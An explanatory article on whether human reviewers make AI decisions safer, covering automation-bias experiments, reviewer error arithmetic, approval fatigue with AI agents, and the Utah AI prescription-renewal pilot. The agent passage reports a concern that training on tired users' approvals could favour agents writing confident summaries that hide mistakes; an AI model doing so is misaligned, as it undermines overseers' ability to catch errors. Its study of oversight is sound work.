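The standard methods also assume that the person's error rates stay the same once the system is in use. In the example with 1,000 X-rays, suppose the doctor now sees only the surgery patients and, without easier cases in between, errs on 35% of them instead of 10%. Total errors would rise from 76 to 126, more than either the model or the doctor would have made alone. The system would keep deferring these cases to the doctor because it learned from the old records.

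People's accuracy changes even within a day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their deferral system considers the time and the person's recent record of right and wrong answers. In tests with simulated people whose accuracy followed that of three real image labellers, the system improved on ordinary deferral by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points. Replaying the labellers' actual answers gave similar gains, though the smallest could have been due to chance.

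However, such a system can measure a person's accuracy only on the cases it defers to them. Once it stops sending cases to a tired doctor, it can't detect that the doctor has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check. They also warn that employers could misuse the records to monitor staff.

Finally, someone has to be available to take the deferred cases, as the Thai eye clinics found. If the hospital in the example has time for only 100 of the 200 surgery patients, the total rises from 76 errors to 96. If there are several types of deferred case, the model should send the doctor those where its expected loss exceeds the doctor's by the most. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) sets a minimum and a maximum for the person's workload during training. It also lets the person's accuracy vary with how many cases they have already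 handled, so an X-ray worth deferring at nine in the morning may not be worth deferring at four in the afternoon. A limit on the average workload can still fail on a busy day. If staff can read 20 deferred X-rays a day and the system sends 10 on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, the average is within the limit, but on Tuesday ten patients have to wait or the doctor has to hurry.

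## Does a person with the final say make the system safer?

The usual argument for having a person approve a model's decisions is that two checks are safer than one. Suppose a model gets 500 of 10,000 cases wrong, and a person working alone would get 10% of cases wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the person should notice 450 of the model's errors and miss 50. A person may also recognise an absurd answer that no developer foresaw, and can stop using a system that has broken down. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs (BMJ Future Health, 2026).

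The argument depends on how good the reviewers are. AHRQ, a US government agency for health care research, cautions that people aren't always as effective and consistent as the argument assumes.

### What a reviewer corrects and what a reviewer spoils

Reviewers can also overturn answers that were right. Let e be the model's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and w the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is

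e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

In the example, the reviewer sees 500 wrong answers and 9,500 right ones. If w is 3%, the results are:

| Share of errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 90% | 50 | 285 | 335 |
| 57% | 215 | 285 | 500 |
| 30% | 350 | 285 | 635 |

Review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > w × (1 − e)

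If a model is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer reduces the total number of errors only if the share of errors they catch is more than 19 times the share of correct answers they overturn. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, it has to be more than 99 times. Over 10,000 cases, the second model would make 100 errors by itself, and a reviewer who catches 90% of errors and overturns 3% of correct answers would raise the total to 307. A hospital that upgrades its model and keeps the same reviewers could therefore end up with more errors than the new model would make by itself.

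The inequality is another form of Campagner and colleagues' condition that overrides must be right more than half the time. The reviewer with the 90% catch rate makes 735 overrides, and 61% of them are right. The reviewer with the 30% catch rate makes 435, and 34% are right.

Even a reviewer who catches only 30% of errors can be worth having. If they override only when they are sure, and so overturn 1% of correct answers instead of 3%, the number of errors falls from 500 to 445. Even at 3%, the reviewer can help if the model's errors are missed cancers and the reviewer's are unnecessary follow-up appointments. The 150 catches then outweigh the 285 wrongful overrides as long as a missed cancer is at least twice as bad as an unnecessary appointment.

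### Cases that are hard for both

The catch rate also depends on which cases the model gets wrong. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 cases are easy and 1,000 are hard, and the model makes most of its errors on the hard ones:

| | Cases | Model's errors | Reviewer's catch rate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,000 | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 400 | 45% | 180 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 55% | 275 |

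This reviewer catches only 55% of the model's errors because the errors cluster in the hard cases. If they fell evenly across all cases, the reviewer would catch 90%. The reviewer also wrongly overrides 285 correct answers, so review leaves 510 errors, slightly more than there would be without it. A hospital that tested the reviewer by planting wrong answers in randomly chosen cases would measure a catch rate of 90% and miss the problem.

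People and models often do poorly on the same cases because both depend on the same blurred scan or incomplete file. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, cites a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved readers' performance overall but led them to follow its wrong suggestions on hard cases.

### When the advice lowers the catch rate

Seeing the model's answer can make a person less likely to notice an error, an effect called automation bias. Researchers often measure it by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

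Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

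| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps are very large, but they probably overstate the harm from wrong advice. The figures of about 80% are for mammograms with correct advice, and the radiologists might have done worse with no advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, also notes that the AI was simulated, so the results don't carry over directly to practice.

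Experience protected people more fully in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans with only nine readers. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way.

Wrong advice may also affect where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which readers' median detection rate for cancer fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that readers spent less time looking at suspicious areas in those cases. If the AI's advice caused this, asking readers to think harder about its answer may not help, because they may never have seen the evidence against it.

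In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a working model that made its own mistakes. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, and again at least two weeks later with the AI's estimate on screen. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of that threshold.

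In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone switched to the AI's wrong answer. In 29, the AI corrected an expert's mistake. By this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good, although the experts' estimates moved closer to the true percentages on average. The 7% understates how readily experts accepted bad advice, because the 560 estimates include many on which the AI was right. But some experts might have changed their answers the second time even without the AI, and the study had no control group to check this.

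Half the estimates had a ten-second countdown. There were 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it. But after those switches, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it.

### Doctors and a failing AI

A reviewer's most important task may be to notice when a reliable system breaks down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 participants in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They describe the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told participants that the AI had classified heart sounds with 96% accuracy in testing.

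Each participant judged 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The AI was right about nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, the on-screen image of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

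In the last block, the AI's advice was always wrong, so the catch rate was the same as accuracy, 58%. Always following the advice would have scored zero. Half the participants also judged each recording before seeing the advice, and their unaided accuracy didn't fall significantly in any block. For them, at least, the drop in aided accuracy seems to have come from the AI's advice, not from harder recordings.

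Participants were also less accurate than the AI in the first block, when it was right 90% of the time. They must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on how often they corrected its one wrong answer. A reviewer who rejected 10% of correct answers would turn 950 of the 9,500 in the opening example into errors, nearly twice as many as the model made.

The experiment was artificial. Participants couldn't examine the patient, the AI always deteriorated in the same order, and few real systems fail so completely. Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue, time pressure and competing demands to make the task harder in practice. But real doctors would often have other information about the patient that could reveal an error.

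### Can training, timing or nudges help?

In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot.

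Physicians with error-free advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 18 points. That is an average over all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, flawed advice lowered accuracy on the other three by about 37 points. Newer chatbots make fewer errors, but the trial measured how doctors respond when an error occurs. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much the training helped, only that it didn't prevent this loss.

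Another common proposal is for people to commit to an answer before they see the model's. Half of Schlicker and colleagues' participants did this, and it didn't improve their performance. In the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. As the AI got worse, they became less confident in their own initial answers, although those answers were about as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians responded to disagreement by doubting themselves instead of the AI.

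A study of skin diagnosis gave a different result. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes how Orson Xu and colleagues tested nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians. People who saw the AI's recommendation first, including physicians, tended to defer to it more. The results may differ because answering first helps only people who trust their first answer. Participants in the heart-sound experiment rated their own listening skill as middling.

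Explanations also had mixed effects in the skin study. They improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even with convincing explanations of wrong answers, perhaps because they could check the reasoning against what they already knew. But Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone* mentions an experiment in which a deliberately biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points even though it explained its answers.

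The form of an explanation may affect how well people use a system's advice. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports on an experiment in which 101 radiologists each reviewed 20 cases with advice from a language model. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy the most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. A list gives radiologists less to check than step-by-step reasoning, where they can look for the step that goes wrong.

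Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result for a remedy for automation bias, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case. The light's colour depended on the average accuracy rating that three other language models gave the recommendation. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

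The traffic light gave physicians new information as well as a reminder to be careful, so part of the gain may come from having three more opinions. It may also have worked unusually well because the researchers had inserted the errors, which other models can probably spot more easily than mistakes they would have made themselves. If a case were hard for all four models for the same reason, the light could be green for a wrong answer.

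### When people rightly overrode the score

The best evidence for human review comes from a software fault in the Allegheny County child abuse hotline's model, which the county introduced in August 2016. The tool scored each call from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of foster care was high enough, the tool marked the call for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it. The county later discovered that some of the model's inputs had been wrong, often because a database query had wrongly returned zero.

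De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Most were the same or close, but workers responded differently when the score was wrong:

- Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the others.
- Among calls that should have carried the mandatory mark, workers investigated about the same share however low the displayed score was.
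- Workers investigated 66% of all calls with a mandatory mark, but 57% of those that had the mark by mistake.

Workers paid at least some attention to the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the highest-risk calls, up from 58%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%.

Visits to the families supported these decisions. Among the investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed scores were too low, but for only 15% of the others. This matters because the "correct" score is only another prediction, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that a decision was right.

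Workers were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues didn't find a similarly clear pattern for overestimates, except at the highest scores. They also cite research on sentencing recommendations in Maryland, where judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but were more likely to accept mistakenly lenient ones for violent crimes. In both settings, people corrected errors in one direction more than the other, so a single catch rate can hide how often they miss each kind of error.

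These workers did better than many of the doctors in the experiments. De-Arteaga and colleagues point to the workers' access to the original records, which were still correct when the score was wrong. The workers also heard the call, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The type of error probably helped too. A faulty database query can affect an easy case as readily as a hard one, so the model's errors were less likely to fall on cases the workers also found hard. The result is less reassuring about errors that come from missing or ambiguous evidence.

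Overrides can also introduce unfairness. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, they found no such racial difference in how closely workers followed the tool's mandatory recommendations. An agency therefore needs to know whose scores people override as well as how often those overrides are right.

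### What happens to the reviewer's skills?

The Allegheny workers' earlier experience raises a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave the same people to monitor the system and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they don't practise, so someone who was an expert before automation may be out of practice when the system fails. Their attention also fades after about half an hour of watching a screen on which little happens. Bainbridge therefore thought that a high degree of automation might increase the training operators need.

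In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported possible signs that doctors became less skilled after they started using AI. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations, and looked only at examinations done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centres introduced the tool and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

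A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter for patients. But the study wasn't randomised, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. It also measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how well they caught the AI's mistakes. Those skills probably overlap, since a doctor who no longer spots an adenoma unaided is also less likely to notice one that the software missed.

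Slow losses of this kind are hard to see while the system works. Suppose the reviewer who catches 90% of errors loses ten percentage points a year and still overturns 3% of correct answers. The number of remaining errors rises by 50 a year, from 335 to 535 in the fourth year, when it first exceeds the number the model would make alone. Regular practice without the AI could slow the decline, though patients in those sessions would lose whatever benefit the AI provides. New staff pose a harder problem, because they may never have done the job without the AI.

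### One reviewer and hundreds of actions

So far the reviewer has had one answer to check at a time. AI agents carry out a task in many steps, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages, so a person who supervises one may have to approve steps throughout the task.

Suppose an agent takes 400 actions and one of them would delete a customer's records. A person who spends 15 seconds on each action needs 100 minutes to review them all. If the reviewer wrongly stops 3% of the harmless actions, they will interrupt the work about 12 times to prevent one error. A reviewer who wants the task finished has a strong reason to start approving everything.

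In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call the result approval fatigue. They argue that agents produce information faster than people can review it, and that regular use weakens the judgement and skills that review requires, so "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research in which experienced software developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed the tests.

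Approving only the plan saves time but hides mistakes in carrying it out. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a user who sees only the high-level plan can't catch an error in a low-level command, while someone who sees every command may miss the important one among hundreds. It recommends measuring how many errors people detect, how well they intervene and how long it takes, instead of only checking that an approval step exists.

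Fatigue could also affect the agents, because developers often train systems on users' reactions. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if tired users approve whatever has a confident summary, training may favour agents that write confident summaries over agents that make their mistakes easy to find. The mechanism is plausible, but they don't present an experiment showing it.

Direct evidence about agents is still limited. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most work on overseeing AI consists of conceptual arguments or controlled studies of artificial tasks. Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, arguing that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as it works. Users may still partly adapt by learning which actions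 deserve attention.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that systems help choose which actions a person reviews. For example, an agent could carry out routine actions freely but ask a reviewer before it deletes, pays for or publishes anything. If only ten of 400 actions fall under that rule, the reviewer can spend two minutes on each and finish in 20 minutes. The rule has to cover every dangerous action, though, and this one would miss a small change to a settings file, which might do serious damage.

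Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors and recording whether reviewers catch them. This is probably the most direct way to estimate the catch rate, but it takes more errors than one might expect, because a reviewer who catches 18 of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The planted errors should also resemble the system's real mistakes, including those in hard cases. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such records are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use them to judge staff.

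### Who takes the blame when review fails?

A doctor who approves a wrong recommendation may be held responsible even if the working conditions made the error almost impossible to catch. As Dovetail explains, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and a person in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over.

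Organisations can have an incentive to give reviewers too little time to find errors. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each case costs little and gives the organisation someone to hold responsible, but allowing enough time for proper review may cost more than the automation saves. A rushed review can even make the system less safe if managers or developers rely on it and do less testing of their own.

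Duke Health's *Comment* describes a framework by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen with four conditions for meaningful review. Reviewers need to know how the system works, have time to assess its output and the authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene in practice. The Allegheny workers could consult the original records and, with a supervisor's approval, dismiss even a mandatory case. A nurse who receives an automatic booking after the patient has left has none of these advantages.

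The conditions make good review possible, but they don't guarantee it. Participants in Schlicker and colleagues' study could replay each recording as often as they liked and were free to reject the AI's advice, yet most didn't notice that the AI was failing. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, argues that an untested review step is only a signature, and that organisations should have to show that their reviewers catch errors.

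Schlicker and colleagues want hospitals and developers to share responsibility with doctors, partly because these organizations can see patterns that an individual doctor can't. If an AI suddenly starts to miss half of all heart murmurs, a doctor who sees two patients with murmurs a week may notice nothing unusual. A hospital that tracks thousands of results could notice within days that the AI is marking a smaller share of them as abnormal.

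## When can the person be taken out?

If reviewers catch few of a system's errors, an organisation can improve their working conditions or remove them. Removing them is safe only if the system makes few serious errors on its own, and poor reviewing is not evidence that it does. Three American systems show what else safe removal requires: a device that screens for diabetic eye disease, a Michigan programme that accused people of unemployment fraud, and an AI that Utah is testing for prescription renewals.

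### A device that answers one question

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy and gives a result without a doctor's interpretation. Abràmoff, who founded the company that makes IDx-DR, and colleagues reported the main trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018). They recruited 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites.

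The device checks only whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. If so, the patient should see an eye specialist, and otherwise they should be tested again in a year. The designers could decide on both responses beforehand because neither depends on anything else about the patient.

The labels were unusually good. Each participant also had wide-field photographs and a scan of the retina, which were better images than the device had. A specialist reading centre graded them on an established scale. It graded the people the device cleared as well, so the trial could count missed cases.

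The makers also controlled the conditions of use. They specified the camera model, and the clinics' own staff took the pictures after four hours of training. The software stayed the same throughout the trial. It prompted staff to retake poor pictures and gave no result if they never got a good enough one. It produced a result for 96% of participants, whereas the model in the Thai eye clinics rejected more than a fifth of images.

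The device detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the other participants. Both rates exceeded the targets set before the trial (85% and 82.5%), although the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 82%. In a clinic where 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the device would find 87 cases, miss 13 and refer 84 people unnecessarily. Only about half the referrals would be correct, which is tolerable when a referral leads to an eye appointment but would be a poor basis for surgery.

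Later evidence suggests the main benefit is that more people get tested. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf et al., 2024) reports a trial that randomised 164 people with diabetes aged 8 to 21. Half had the AI test at their diabetes clinic, and the rest got the usual referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye exam within six months, compared with 22% of the others. In the AI group, 64% of those the AI referred went on to see an eye doctor.

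If the adult detection rate also held for these patients, the device would find 87 of every 100 cases, and about 56 of those patients would reach a doctor. An eye doctor who never missed a case would find only 22 of the 100 if 22% of patients visited. The trial was too small and short to show whether the device saves sight, but it shows why a fair comparison has to include people who would otherwise go untested.

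Errors are harder to count in ordinary use than in the trial. Specialists see the patients the device refers, so clinics can learn about false alarms, but clinics don't usually re-examine the people it clears. The yearly repeat test can catch a missed case, though an eye that was hard to read the first time may still be hard to read.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced its MiDAS system in October 2013. MiDAS used fixed rules instead of supervised learning, but it is a clear example of what can happen when a government removes people from a decision. It compared what claimants and employers had reported. If the reports didn't match, it could send the claimant a questionnaire, and if the claimant didn't reply within ten days, it could issue a fraud finding against them.

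The system found mismatches between two records, but that wasn't enough to decide that someone had committed fraud. Fraud requires intent, and a mismatch can have many innocent causes. The system created some mismatches by spreading a worker's earnings for a quarter evenly over its weeks. Someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March could therefore seem to have hidden income. Many people never saw the questionnaire because it went to an online account they no longer used.

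A fraud finding could bring a penalty of four times the disputed benefits on top of repayment, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. The agency stopped making fully automated findings in August 2015 and later reviewed those from the previous 22 months:

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

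An earlier review of 22,427 of the automated findings had put the error rate at 93%. The difference between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much the staff helped, because nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random. But the 44% shows that involving staff didn't guarantee a sound decision. Both groups of findings started from the same faulty idea of what counted as evidence of fraud.

Michigan could have discovered the problem by carefully checking just ten findings chosen at random. If 85% of findings are wrong, a sample of that size will contain eight or nine mistakes on average.

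### How much a clean record proves

A small sample is enough to reveal a terrible system, but showing that a system is very safe takes far more cases. Suppose a system's true error rate is p and its cases are independent. The chance of seeing no errors in n cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. Taking logarithms,

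n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If nobody finds an error in n cases, we can therefore be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this *rule of three* for doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

The Utah pilot uses blocks of 250 and 1,000 cases. For a service that renews 100,000 prescriptions a year, clean records of different lengths would leave room for these numbers of errors:

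| Cases without an error | Error rate could still be as high as | Wrong renewals a year |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. But they assume that the reviewers notice every error. If reviewers catch only a share c of them, the limit becomes 3/(c × n). For example, if reviewers miss half the errors and find none in 250 cases, they have shown only that the error rate is probably below 2.4%.

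The cases also have to resemble the ones that come later. If 250 cases are spread evenly over nine classes of drug, each class has about 28, and finding no errors in one class is compatible with an error rate of about 10%. So the error rate for one kind of drug could be much higher than the overall limit of 1.2%.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, a health technology company, began renewing prescriptions in Utah in January 2026 under an agreement that temporarily waives some state rules. Its AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't change the dose or start a new drug. It can renew about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, but not controlled substances, injections or short courses of antibiotics.

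The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how the AI renews a prescription. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or its label, and the system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national database. The AI then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any tests the patient should have had. It must pass the case to a doctor if the answers conflict, the case is complicated, or the request falls outside medical guidelines. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI.

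The agreement removes doctors' review in three phases:

- **Phase one:** for the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- **Phase two:** for the next 1,000 patients, a doctor checks every renewal afterwards.
- **Phase three:** doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Published accounts differ on how strict these phases are. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the 250 and 1,000 requests are counted separately for each group of medicines, which would be a much stronger test than the agreement's overall count. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that phase two checks 10% of cases, which would be a weaker test.

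The agreement also names several measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't give the figures that would justify moving to the next phase. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since asked companies, in its application form *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, for the benchmarks they must meet to advance and a plan for going back a phase if results worsen.

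### The early results

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew and asked for more information in the rest. A second doctor reviewed those cases. In 97% of all recommended renewals, at least one doctor thought renewal was appropriate.

The 97% is generous because a second opinion could only raise it. Of 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor accepted 91, and a second doctor accepted about six of the other nine but did not review the 91. If a second doctor had also queried 9% of those, both doctors would have accepted only about 83. Some disagreement between doctors is normal, so neither 97% nor 83% is the system's true accuracy.

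The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and could see what the AI had recommended, so automation bias may have made them more likely to agree with it. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has started an independent review. According to Nonalgorithmic, ten volunteer clinicians are carrying it out.

Doctors judged the AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state welcomes overcaution in a new system and isn't rushing to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. That would help patients who don't need a doctor, but the AI would then decide cases it had previously passed to doctors. The earlier results don't show how well it would handle those cases alone.

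Nonalgorithmic cites later, less favorable data that the Utah public radio station KUER published in October, after the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained them. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. This seems hard to reconcile with the 72%, but that figure may exclude requests that failed before the AI reached a recommendation, for example because the drug wasn't on the list.

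The data also include 13 renewals with safety concerns in which both doctors disagreed with the AI. If these were among the fewer than 600 completed renewals, the rate is at least 2.2%. Because the sample is small, the long-run rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 4%. At 2.2%, a service handling 100,000 renewals a year would have about 2,200 such cases. The rule of three no longer applies because it assumes that no failures were observed.

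A disputed renewal doesn't necessarily harm anyone. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that disagreements had carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. But doctors were checking every renewal at the time, so the lack of reported serious incidents is evidence about the safety of the AI and the doctors together.

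There is also no comparison group. Doctors make mistakes in ordinary renewals too, and if the same reviewers queried 5% of those, a rate of 2.2% would look good. The state could measure the rate for ordinary renewals by mixing them with the AI's and not telling reviewers which were which. It would still have to compare patients' health to learn whether easier renewals help. According to the status page, the state doesn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

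### Has Utah removed the doctors yet?

At last report, the pilot had not moved to phase two. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that doctors still reviewed every refill and that the company expected to switch to full automation soon. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after the launch. Nonalgorithmic's November account describes the later phases as part of the design but doesn't mention a move to phase two.

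The 2,317 requests are well above the threshold of 250, but that doesn't establish whether phase two can begin, because the state has said that the system must also show consistent safety first. If the threshold applies to each class of drug, it also matters whether requests or only completed renewals count. The agreement lists nine classes, so the requests average about 257 per class, and several classes could have passed 250. But there were fewer than 600 completed renewals, so if only those count, at most two classes could have passed.

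A doctor made the final decision on each renewal, so all the published results come from decision support, even though people often describe the pilot as autonomous medicine.

### The licensing board and the missing records

In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The signatories argued that every refill requires a clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep refilling without that judgement may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also complained that the board had learned of the pilot only once it was running.

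The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It said that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that the state could change or cancel it if the system missed its safety benchmarks, and that the pilot was safe because a doctor was checking every refill. The doctor's check is a good reason not to stop phase one, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to automated refills, since phase three would remove it.

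KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) quotes Daniel Aaron, a law professor with a medical degree, who wanted the state to suspend and redesign the pilot. He saw flaws in how Doctronic collects data and feared that the pilot could harm patients without producing reliable evidence. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

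Much of the dispute is about what information the AI has. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected. A full medical record would also show blood tests, blood pressure, new diagnoses and doctors' notes. Suppose a man takes metformin for diabetes, and a recent test shows that his kidneys have deteriorated, but he hasn't heard the result. He tells the AI that he feels well and has had his tests. The AI recommends renewal, and a reviewing doctor who sees only the AI's interview agrees. This counts as a success in the statistics, but agreement between the AI and a doctor can't reveal errors caused by information they both lack.

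Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who point out that escalation has the same weakness. A rule that sends patients with poor kidney function to a doctor doesn't help a patient whose test result the system can't access.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy answered these concerns in May in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The office accepts that full records would allow better decisions, but notes that other prescribers often lack them. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. Online doctors renew prescriptions for patients they have never met, and busy clinics approve refills with little individual review. The office also cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Strict record requirements could exclude many of the people who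 have the most trouble getting a renewal.

The memo considers three options: require either the patient's records or a free telehealth appointment, recommend both but let patients decline, or change nothing. It chooses the second and proposes recording why patients decline. One of its main reasons is that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most.

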